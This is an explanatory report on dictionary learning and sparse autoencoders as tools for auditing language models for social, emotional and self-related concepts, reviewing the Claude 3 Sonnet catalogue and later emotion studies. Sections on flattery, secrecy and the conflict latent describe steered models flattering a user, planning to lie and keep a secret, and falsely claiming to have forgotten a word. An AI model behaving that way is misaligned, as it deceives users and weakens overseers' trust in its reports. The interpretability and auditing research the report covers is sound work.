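# Searching trained models for unexpected social and mental-state concepts with dictionary learning

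## What a dictionary search is and why an auditor would run one

Dictionary learning breaks the internal activity of a neural network into components. A researcher records the numbers that a network computes while it processes text, then trains a second, much simpler network to rewrite each record as a sum of a few components from a very large set, called the dictionary. Many of its entries respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a computer program or a speaker torn between two choices. Nobody picks the entries in advance, so an auditor who looks through them may find a concept that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers have searched dictionaries for what language models represent about people, minds, emotions and social relations, and about the models themselves.

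In this report, an auditor is anyone who examines a trained model to learn what it represents and how it may behave, often before its developer releases it. Auditors usually use probes, which are classifiers that each detect one concept in a model's internal activity. To build a probe for sadness, an auditor collects passages about sad people and passages about other things, runs both sets through the model, and fits a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell them apart. If the classifier also sorts new passages correctly, the activity carries information about sadness. But the concept has to be chosen first, so an auditor who never thinks of embarrassment won't test for it, no matter how many other probes they build.

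Even an auditor who can name a concept to look for may name the wrong one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for facts such as "black has a piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the other player. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds that a successful probe can detect something the trained model never uses, because many properties of the input are easy to read off even from a network with random weights.

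### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, which is a long vector of numbers. An auditor usually can't read concepts from the individual numbers, because a single number, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the activation space instead of its own number.

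When there are more directions than dimensions, some of them must overlap. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Suppose sadness has the direction (1, 0) and "this is a question" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a token has the question concept at strength 1 and no sadness, its activation is (0.6, 0.8), and a reading along the sadness direction gives 0.6 when it should give 0. This false reading is called interference. A network can tolerate it as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one token, because most of the overlapping directions are then inactive and a threshold can remove the small errors that remain.

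A layer can hold many more concepts if few of them are present at the same time. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that recovers every possible combination of present concepts needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number present at once. Methods that exploit sparsity need a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. The mathematics is more certain than whether large language models store their concepts in superposition. Small artificial networks clearly do, but Templeton and colleagues call superposition a useful theory that nobody has tested very much.

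### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x they compute

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds an offset b. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The result, z, holds the firing strength of each latent, or dictionary entry. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its firing strength, sums the results, and adds an offset c to produce the reconstruction, x̂. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. Fewer than 300 of those latents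 fired on an average token.

Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, written here for directions of length one, and λ sets its weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* why both terms are needed. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without disentangling anything. With a heavy penalty, few latents fire, which makes them easier to interpret but loses information about the activation. No measurement determines the right λ. Templeton and colleagues say that reconstruction error and sparsity together are only a proxy for interpretability, and that they do not know a principled way to trade error against sparsity.

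Later designs mostly change how sparsity is enforced. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing firing strength. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one as long as the average stays fixed.

A two-dimensional example shows what an auditor can learn from the dictionary. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), we ignore the offset, and the encoder sets all but two latents to zero. One has the direction (1, 0) and fires at 1.5. The other has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and fires at 0.8. The decoder adds (1.5, 0) and (0.48, 0.64) to get (1.98, 0.64). The reconstruction error is (0.02, 0.36), and its squared length is 0.13, or 2.6% of the activation's squared length of 5. The auditor can describe each of the two latents and read the token as a mixture of those two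 concepts. The remaining 2.6% has no description and may still be important, even though it is small.

In this example, setting both latents to 1.25 would give exactly (2, 1). But those firing strengths add up to 2.5 instead of 2.3. With λ at 1, this perfect answer has a loss of 2.5, while the imperfect one has a loss of 2.43. Training under this penalty therefore favours firing strengths that are somewhat too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it is one reason the newer designs exist.

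A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds that same activation. A transcoder takes in what enters a part of the network, usually the block of neurons in one layer known as the MLP, and predicts what comes out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Each latent now represents a step of computation that takes in a certain pattern and puts out a certain direction. That makes it easier to trace how one latent feeds another. Shi and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an early latent to a later one is its firing strength times a number that depends only on the weights. The tracing holds for the transcoder, but it holds for the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the model well. Published results on this are mixed. In one set of small models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the balance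 of sparsity and accuracy, but on six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B they did strictly worse.

### The search, step by step

The auditor first runs the model on a large body of text and stores the activations at a chosen layer. The choice of text and layer affects what the search can find. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract concepts there. Their text resembled the model's original training data and included none of the formatted conversations between a human and an assistant that the model is used for. Many latents responded to such conversations anyway.

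The auditor then trains the dictionary. This takes a lot of compute, but the auditor only has to do it once and can use the same dictionary to investigate any number of questions.

Training produces latents that are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, the auditor collects the passages where it fires most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common, often including passages where it doesn't fire for contrast. Shu and colleagues also describe labeling a latent using the words that its direction makes the model more likely to produce. The labels are guesses of varying quality, and their errors carry over into later steps.

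Most of the list will have nothing to do with people or minds, so an auditor interested in those subjects must now cut it down. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped 16,384 labelled latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found that many were about programming and code. The simplest filter is to search the labels for words like "emotion" or "trust". Another is to run prompts and see which latents fire. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest latents on a single prompt often had to do with punctuation or particular words, so they kept only latents that fired on every prompt in one set and on none in a contrasting set. They also looked at the neighbours of an interesting latent, since latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings. These methods become hard to use with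 a big dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that reading top examples, browsing one latent at a time and searching for a chosen concept are poor ways to explore, and offer a tool that groups the labels into nested clusters.

The last step is steering, in which the auditor raises or lowers a latent while the model is running and observes how its answers change. In the version Hussein and colleagues explain, the encoder turns the activation into firing strengths, the auditor changes one of them, and the decoder's altered reconstruction replaces the original activation in the model. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence for the label because the label came from passages on which the latent fires,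 and a wrong one would have been unlikely to predict the result in a conversation where the latent would not otherwise fire.

The experiment shows that pushing the model along this direction changes its output in the expected way. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, where a latent never reaches ten times its maximum. Setting a latent to zero on text where it fires tests this more directly, but each latent at each position needs its own run of the model. Templeton and colleagues therefore often estimated the effects first with attribution, which needs less compute and multiplies a latent's firing strength by the sensitivity of the output to its direction. In their case studies, the estimates correlated at 0.8 with the effects of actually switching latents off.

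### How much of a surprise a find can be

"Unanticipated" can mean several things, depending on what the auditor brought to the search.

In the least demanding kind of dictionary search, the auditor names a concept and looks for its latent. An auditor who searches the labels for "deception" and gets a hit learns that the dictionary contains such a latent, but already had the concept in mind. The advantage over a probe is mainly convenience, since the auditor can find a latent with one or a few well-chosen prompts, while a probe may need its own dataset. Templeton and colleagues tried to build probes from the same few prompts that had led them to their latents, by subtracting the model's activity on the negative examples from its activity on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They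 note that the test used very few examples and that probes with proper datasets may do better. A hit is also weak evidence that the concept is prominent in the model, because a common word is likely to match something among millions of labels.

In a more open search, the auditor gives the model a conversation without choosing a concept to look for, then checks which latents activate. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to "forget" something, and the model claimed that it had, although a model of this type cannot forget on request. One of the latents active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The researchers write that they might not have predicted this concept, and they would have had to predict it to train a probe for it. The auditor's choice of situation still affects which latents turn up. A prompt that invites a falsehood is likely to activate latents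 about dilemmas, and auditors learn nothing about situations they didn't think to test.

Reading the latents that fire can also mislead an auditor, because the strongest ones aren't necessarily those that matter most for the answer. The same team asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched latents off one at a time. The latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th by firing strength. An auditor who read only the ten strongest latents would have found three of the ten most influential, while the top ten by attribution included eight of them.

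The most open search covers the whole dictionary. The auditor chooses only a rule for ranking latents, such as how differently they fire for two versions of a model, and then reads from the top. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models, can be used for this kind of comparison. The rule still reflects a loose expectation, but it can lead to findings that nobody would have hypothesized. One team compared the outputs of two sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings correctly in historical texts. Another ranked latents by how well they predicted which answers human raters preferred, and found that raters often preferred the toxic answers in the data.

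An empty result from any of these searches is only weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the dictionary may have no latent for a concept the model does represent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that an SAE has to be very large to recover all the relevant concepts of a language model, and Templeton and colleagues thought that even their largest dictionary was probably orders of magnitude too small.

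### Why dictionaries may suit unknown concepts

By 2025 there was good reason to doubt that dictionaries were worth using. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the evidence before they argue for a way around the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) set up 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers to do them from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers that used a dictionary's latents did no better than those that used the raw activations, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that several simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected them better than the dictionary did. Prompting and further training were also better ways to make a model talk about a chosen concept. The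 interpretability team at Google DeepMind responded to results like these by giving SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues observe that the concept is an input in every one of these tasks, because somebody has already decided to look for, say, basketball players. They expect dictionaries to do worse than other methods on such tasks. A reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates, so a classifier that works from it starts at a disadvantage. Companies also train their models to follow instructions, so a dictionary is unlikely to steer a model better than a plain prompt does. But the methods that do better on these tasks don't help when the concept is the output and the task is to list concepts that meet some condition.

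They give two main examples of such tasks. In the first, researchers who wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted clicks, and turned their labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. In the second, researchers at Anthropic studied a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. An unknown concept in this sense can be as ordinary as "rabbit", since what is unknown beforehand is that this concept is the answer to the question.

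The most useful part of the argument for an auditor is that a latent may work well enough as a source of ideas even if it misses half the cases of its concept and so makes a bad detector. Once the concept has a name, the researcher can label every text in the data for it directly, which exposes the latent's errors, and then discard the latent. An auditor therefore does better to use dictionaries and probes together, using the dictionary to find a concept and a probe built for that concept to monitor it. Shi and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, and insist on a separate test of any concept found with a dictionary before anyone relies on it for detection.

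It is less clear how far this carries over to concepts of minds and selves. Anyone can check whether a headline mentions a protest, but if a latent's label is "the assistant is hiding a doubt", there may be nothing in the text to check it against, and the auditor has to fall back on steering and similar interventions. The check can also expose false finds but can't reveal concepts for which the dictionary has no latent. The split between bad results on known concepts and good results on unknown ones may also partly reflect what is easy to score. Detection tasks have right answers, so failures are obvious, whereas a search that finds nothing interesting is seldom published. Peng and colleagues concede that some newer work reports better results for SAEs on known concepts, and that readers who think steering and detection are the problems that matter have no reason to be persuaded by their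 distinction. The argument still seems sound as a reason for auditors to run these searches, but it is much less useful for deciding when to believe the results.

### Models that should know little about people

A developer may also want to search a model that is meant to contain little knowledge of people, such as one trained only on material from a narrow technical field, to see whether it picked up ideas about persons, feelings or relationships anyway. Probes are awkward here because the list of possible social concepts is endless, and a dictionary offers a way to search without writing that list. The closest published work, *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), studies the opposite case. It applies SAEs to a model trained on Jane Austen, where social content is expected, and uses the latents to examine the training text.

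The developer of a narrow model hopes the search will find nothing, but that is the result a dictionary supports least. The choice of text also matters more than usual. If the auditor trains the dictionary only on technical passages, it won't form latents for grief or friendship, even if the model represents those concepts. If the auditor adds novels and conversations, some latents will respond to words about people merely because those words are in the input, and the auditor then has to work out whether the model has learned anything about what the words mean.

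## Social and self-related latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published the first large catalogue of latents from a commercial language model in May 2024. Eight months earlier, its researchers had used sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a much larger one. Templeton and colleagues found that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their catalogue includes latents for flattery, secrecy, sadness and robots, and several that fire when a user asks the model about itself. Claude 3 Sonnet is now an old model, so the catalogue is mainly useful to auditors as a set of worked examples, which vary in how convincing they are.

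### The three dictionaries

The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on residual stream activations at one layer halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. It is smaller than the MLP, so training a dictionary on it takes less compute. It also suits concepts that several earlier layers build together, because it contains the sum of their contributions. However, a dictionary trained at the halfway point can't capture all of a concept if later layers supply part of it.

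In all three dictionaries, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured by any latent the team could have labelled. Latents that never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens were considered dead. These made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

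The team interpreted the latents by reading passages from two public research datasets. Neither these passages nor the dictionaries' training text included formatted chats. A latent's label therefore describes what it responds to in other kinds of writing, and an auditor who sees the latent fire in a chat has to assume that it means the same thing there.

### Finding latents among millions

Templeton and colleagues could not read millions of latents, so they used a few simple search methods. Most often they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at the latents that fired most strongly on a particular word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent was for that bridge. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Even a precise prompt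 brings up several candidates, so the auditor has to read their labels to choose among them.

The team narrowed down the candidates by comparing contrasting sets of prompts. They sometimes asked a Claude model to write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. They also looked at the neighbours of interesting latents.

Attribution instead starts from a word in the model's output. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to "cannot" in the model's refusal was a general harm latent, which fired on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The auditor can find the concept behind the refusal this way without guessing it first, but still has to decide that the refusal is worth investigating.

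### Flattery, empathy and secrecy

Many of the social latents in the catalogue represent concepts the team already considered relevant to safety. One fires on extravagant praise, such as a courtier's flattery of an emperor. The researchers tested it with a prompt in which a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model replied that the saying was old and well known. With the latent held at five times its normal maximum, the model called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius".

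Another latent fires on passages about secrecy and discretion, from covert military operations to anonymous donations. When the team held it at five times its maximum activation and gave the model a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning before replying, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

To steer the model, the team changed one latent in the reconstruction and then added the reconstruction error back, at every token. This left the rest of the activation unchanged, so any change in the answer came from that latent. Interesting changes usually required firing strengths that the latent never reached in the training text. The researchers suspect this is because several related latents would normally fire together, while they were raising only one. At 100 times the latent's maximum in the training text, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated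 indefinitely.

For seven concepts, the team also compared steering with a latent to steering with a probe built from one or two pairs of examples. The probe's direction worked about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement, but only the latent changed the model's answers usefully for secrecy, sycophancy and three other concepts. The comparison favours latents because the team chose cases where steering with latents had already succeeded and adjusted the strength of the probe directions by hand.

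Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), describes the earlier steering experiments as qualitative. Those experiments show that the secrecy latent can push the model toward secretive behaviour, but not how often the latent is active when the model deceives someone without steering. An auditor would need to know this before using the latent as a warning sign.

Some of the names also suggest more than the passages support. The empathy latent, nicknamed "yeah, me too", fires when a speaker claims to share something with another person, such as being an orphan or wearing braces. The paper discusses it under sycophancy and lists it in the appendix under deception and social manipulation. Most of the published examples read like ordinary conversation, though a speaker could use such a remark to flatter or manipulate someone.

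Another latent is called "treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI system cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. But the latent's published examples include companies that add advertisements after they dominate a market and prosecutors who break their word after a confession. The appendix describes the latent as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. An auditor who saw only the short name might take the latent as evidence about AI takeover, when it represents a much broader idea of betrayal.

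Steering can also produce text that looks like an emotional reaction. When the researchers held a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested a kind of internal conflict. But steering strongly toward hatred might produce hateful text about any subject, including the model itself, and we can't tell from the transcript alone which explanation is right.

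### The conflict latent

The latent for inner conflict was more surprising, since the researchers noticed it while examining which latents were active just before Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation before the reply, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Raising a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

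The latent fires on passages about many kinds of dilemma, including a computer hobbyist's mixed feelings about a court case involving Apple, so its activation is not enough to conclude that the model was torn about lying. Among its neighbours, Templeton and colleagues found latents for balancing tradeoffs close to others for opposing principles and legal conflict, and a separate region for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. Anthropic's public summary of the work also lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* adds labels for "hesitation detection" and "competing tradeoffs".

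Asking a model to forget a word that is still in the conversation is somewhat contradictory, so the conflict latent may have fired because of the contradiction, without representing anything about the model's own honesty. The steering result doesn't settle the question, since steering with the honesty latent had the same effect. It would help to know how often the conflict latent fires before truthful replies to equally awkward requests. The finding comes from a single conversation, but it gives an auditor a good hypothesis to test.

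### How the model gets from "alone" to "sad"

One experiment examined a simple inference about a person's feelings. The researchers gave the model the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked for the latents that made it favour "sad" over "happy" as the next word.

For a latent at a given token, the attribution is

attribution = z × (g · d)

where z is the latent's firing strength and d is its direction. The vector g is the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for "sad" minus its score for "happy" would change if the activation changed slightly. Suppose a latent fires at 3, and one unit along its direction raises the lead of "sad" by 0.2. Its attribution is 0.6. A latent that fires at 10 but has no effect on the lead gets an attribution of zero. Subtracting the score for "happy" also removes latents that only make an emotion word more likely,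 because they raise both scores by about the same amount.

A latent for wanting to be alone and a latent for sadness had the two largest attributions. They also had the two largest effects when the team measured effects directly by switching latents off. The first fired from the word "alone" onward. The sadness latent fired on "John feels", although the prompt contains no statement that John is sad.

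Ranking latents by firing strength was less useful. Leaving aside latents that fire at the start of any text, the latent for the wish to be alone still came first, but the next two were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Across this prompt and the one about Kobe Bryant, firing strength had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of switching a latent off, compared with 0.8 for attribution.

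This is stronger evidence than the steering transcripts because the latents fire at their natural strengths and the model's answer depends on them. It shows that the model represents sadness after reading that John wants to be alone, and that this representation helps determine the next word. It doesn't show that the model tracks John's mind in any richer sense, because people in stories who ask to be left alone are often sad, and learning that association would be enough to produce the result. A harder test could add a second character with a different mood or give John a happy reason for wanting to be alone.

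The researchers also chose the two answers to compare, "sad" and "happy". If the model represented John as tired, and tiredness made both answers equally likely, the latent for tiredness would rank near the bottom. They report that choosing a different comparison word can bring up less relevant latents. For some other prompts, they used attribution and mainly found latents tied to the input or the output, with little of interest in between. They suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happens before or after the layer they studied.

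### Questions to the model about itself

To look for the model's representation of itself, the team asked it "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They collected the latents that fired most strongly across these prompts, then removed any that also fired when a user asked about today's weather, to exclude latents that respond to the chat format or to questions in general. The twelve latents in the paper's table all come from the smallest dictionary. The right-hand column below matches them to the themes in Templeton and colleagues' summary of the result.

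| What the label describes | Theme in the summary |
|---|---|
| Saying "I'm fine" or giving another positive but insincere reply | None |
| Ghosts, souls, angels and other spirits | Ghosts or spirits |
| Using "she" or "he" for a robot or AI | Robots |
| Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings | Robots |
| An AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity | Destructive AI |
| Being trapped or confined, for instance in a bottle | Entrapment |
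| Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency | Consciousness, emotions, moral agency |
| First-person words such as "I" and "me" | None |
| Quotation marks and reported speech | None |
| Negation and absence | None |
| Employees doing their job in a service role | None |
| Fictional characters who realise they are fictional | None |

The words "consciousness", "emotions" and "moral agency" in the summary all come from one latent's label, which is about machines lacking these things. Someone who read only the summary might imagine three separate latents, each representing something the model attributes to itself. The summary omits six of the twelve latents, and several of those six are mundane. One is for service work, which reasonably describes what an assistant does, and another is for "I'm fine", an expected answer from anyone asked how they are doing.

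The weather question is also a weak control because, unlike it, the other four questions use the word "you" and mostly ask about thoughts or feelings. Some of the latents may respond to questions about thoughts or feelings regardless of who is being asked. To find out, a researcher could put the same questions to a human character in a story and remove the latents that also fire there. The latents about robots and AI would probably remain, since the model has no obvious reason to represent robots or AI when the character is human.

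Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They explain the safety-relevant latents in general by noting that varied training text includes countless stories about killer robots, and the same explanation probably applies here. The appendix lists six more latents under "Representations of Self", from the largest dictionary. They include one for inanimate objects that show desires, goals or sentience, another for inanimate objects that lack sentience, and a third for the limitations of ChatGPT and other language models. The model evidently has concepts for both sides of the question of whether a machine can have a mind, as one would expect if its training text included arguments about it.

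The researchers warn against reading these results as facts about the model's own nature. When a latent for dangerous AI or consciousness fires, that doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. They suggest that the model may use latents about emotions when it tells a user that it has none, and a latent about harmful AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. They leave open how the model uses these latents.

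### The assistant latent

The researchers steered one latent connected with the model's role. It fires especially reliably on prompts in the chat format, and they speculate that it plays an important part in representing the assistant persona. Asked who it was, the unmodified model answered that it was an AI created by Anthropic. After the researchers set the latent to minus two times its maximum, the model answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

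An encoder can't produce a negative firing strength, so this setting pushes the activation in the opposite direction to the latent, further than switching the latent off would. The result shows that the direction can affect whether the model describes itself as an AI. But in ordinary text the latent also activates on passages with an interviewer, a host, a secretary and a character in a game, so it may represent a speaker's role in a dialogue more than an AI. The steered model also still offered to help, so it kept part of the assistant's manner.

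### Limits of a hand-picked catalogue

The appendix of safety-relevant latents has about 90 entries, chosen from dictionaries with millions of alive latents. It shows that Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain a latent that responds to flattery or betrayal, and the steering tests show that some of these latents can change the model's behaviour. Because the researchers selected the entries for their subject, the appendix doesn't show how common social latents are. Judging whether six latents about the self are many or few for a dictionary of this size would require a count from a random sample.

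The quality checks don't cover most of the social latents either. The team asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well labels matched the passages on which latents fired. They did this in detail for four latents with straightforward meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. The strongest activations almost always matched the label, and weaker ones matched less well. The team also found that randomly chosen latents were more specific than randomly chosen neurons, which supports the method in general but doesn't verify the label of a particular latent for empathy or entrapment. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of passages about the concept, and the team made only a basic check with the bridge latent.

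A missing latent is even weaker evidence, because the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs although the model could name them all. Templeton and colleagues thought the existence of their safety-relevant latents was unsurprising, and distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They were more interested in when the latents fire, including whether they fire when users ask about the model's goals or subjective experience. Later studies of emotion latents tested part of that question more systematically.

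## Emotion and mental-state latents in later dictionaries

The experiment on John's sadness covered one sentence in one model. Later studies looked for emotions across thousands of texts. Some used open models with public dictionaries, so other researchers can repeat them. Researchers have also steered latents to see when a model claims to be conscious. Dictionaries have provided much less evidence of what a model represents about other people's beliefs.

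### How three open models infer an emotion

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, used dictionaries to trace how a model infers what someone feels. They studied Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which have about 16,000 latents per layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from Llama Scope, a similar public set with about 32,000. Both sets cover every layer, so the researchers could track how the active latents changed from layer to layer.

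They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had named their own emotion as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. They put each text into the prompt "In this text: [text], the emotion implied is:" and compared the model's scores for the six emotion words. They recorded which latents fired on the last token of the prompt. For each emotion, they kept the 5% with the highest average firing strength. Software grouped the labels of these latents into 82 topics, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the topics into syntax, concepts and emotions.

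In all three models, latents for punctuation, formatting and code dominated the early layers, followed by latents for subjects and events, and then latents for emotions. The earlier kinds stayed active, and the concept latents were strongest in the final phase.

One text was about an aeroplane that hit heavy turbulence and suddenly dropped. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for stunts and action sequences in film and television fired at layer 16. It strongly affected a latent for evacuations and emergency responses at layer 17, which in turn affected a latent for fear at layer 18. More fear latents followed, ending with one for intense reactions of fear and horror at layer 25, the final layer. The researchers had chosen fear as one of their six emotions, but they had not set out to look for stunts or evacuations.

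A layer can carry information about an emotion even if no latent for that emotion fires there. Shu, Singh and ElSherief also trained classifiers on the latents at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they could reliably tell fear from anger after layer 13, several layers before the first fear latent fired in the aeroplane example. The researchers think the classifiers were picking up concepts that go along with an emotion, such as an emergency, which seems plausible. An auditor who searched only layer 14 might therefore find no latent labelled "fear", even though the model already separates frightened writers from angry ones.

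The researchers read the latents when the model was about to write an emotion word, so some of the late latents may represent the upcoming answer more than the writer's feelings. Reading them in the middle of the text, or before a question unrelated to emotion, would help separate the two.

### Which latents changed the answer

The team then switched off each candidate latent in the last phase and measured how much the score for the emotion word changed. They kept the top 5% by average effect and worked backwards to find the earlier latents that most affected those. This left 105 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 256 in Gemma 2 9B and 92 in Llama 3.1 8B. Twenty-eight of the 105 came from the first two phases, and most of those were for syntax and affected more than four of the six emotions.

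Finally, the team trained a multiplier for each of these latents so that the model would name emotions more accurately while its general predictions changed little. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model recognises most texts that express an emotion and seldom assigns that emotion to other texts.

| Emotion | Last-phase latents with large effects | F1, plain prompt | F1, six examples in the prompt | F1, steered latents |
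|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 36 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Anger | 31 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Fear | 30 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Sadness | 28 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Disgust | 19 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Surprise | 17 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The counts add up to 161 for only 77 different latents because many latents affect several emotions. One, labeled "emotions and their expressions in various contexts", counts for all six.

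Steering raised the average F1 from 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.62 to 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.63 to 0.70 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the same number of random latents had no effect. Steering the latents that fired most strongly helped less than steering those with the largest effects, which agrees with the finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that how strongly a latent fires poorly predicts its influence.

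Shu, Singh and ElSherief conclude that the models represent disgust weakly and diffusely. The latents that drove the answer "disgust" had labels about power dynamics, opinions and "personal identity crises", but none about disgust. The researchers describe the identity-crisis latent as related to disgust because of its effect.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Adding six examples to the prompt, one for each emotion, raised Gemma 2 2B's F1 for disgust from 0.28 to 0.61 without any change to the model. The model therefore already had much of the information it needed and may have answered "disgust" too rarely. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.60 with no examples. The dictionaries could also be part of the problem, since they are small and the team didn't try the wider ones, which they say might capture finer concepts. The labels are unreliable too, and one latent that affected all six emotions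 has a label about programming and software development.

### The 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic took a different approach in the same month. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and built a direction for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the researchers had earlier explored emotion latents in a dictionary, which helped shape the project, but the published experiments use the list.

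For each word, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not contain the emotion word or a direct synonym. The team averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then computed

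v = m − m̄

where m is the average over the 1,200 stories for that emotion and m̄ is the average over all the emotions. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from v. This makes it less likely that v responds to something unrelated to emotion, though the researchers think some of these confounds remain.

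Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the directions respond to meaning. In one prompt, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, feel great and want more. When the team changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy. The main axis among the directions runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates with human ratings at 0.81. Another axis follows intensity, with a correlation of 0.66. The team report that an earlier study, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), found the same two axes among emotion latents from sparse autoencoders. The dictionary and the list therefore led to a similar overall structure, but the team warn that even a simple model of word meanings might produce it.

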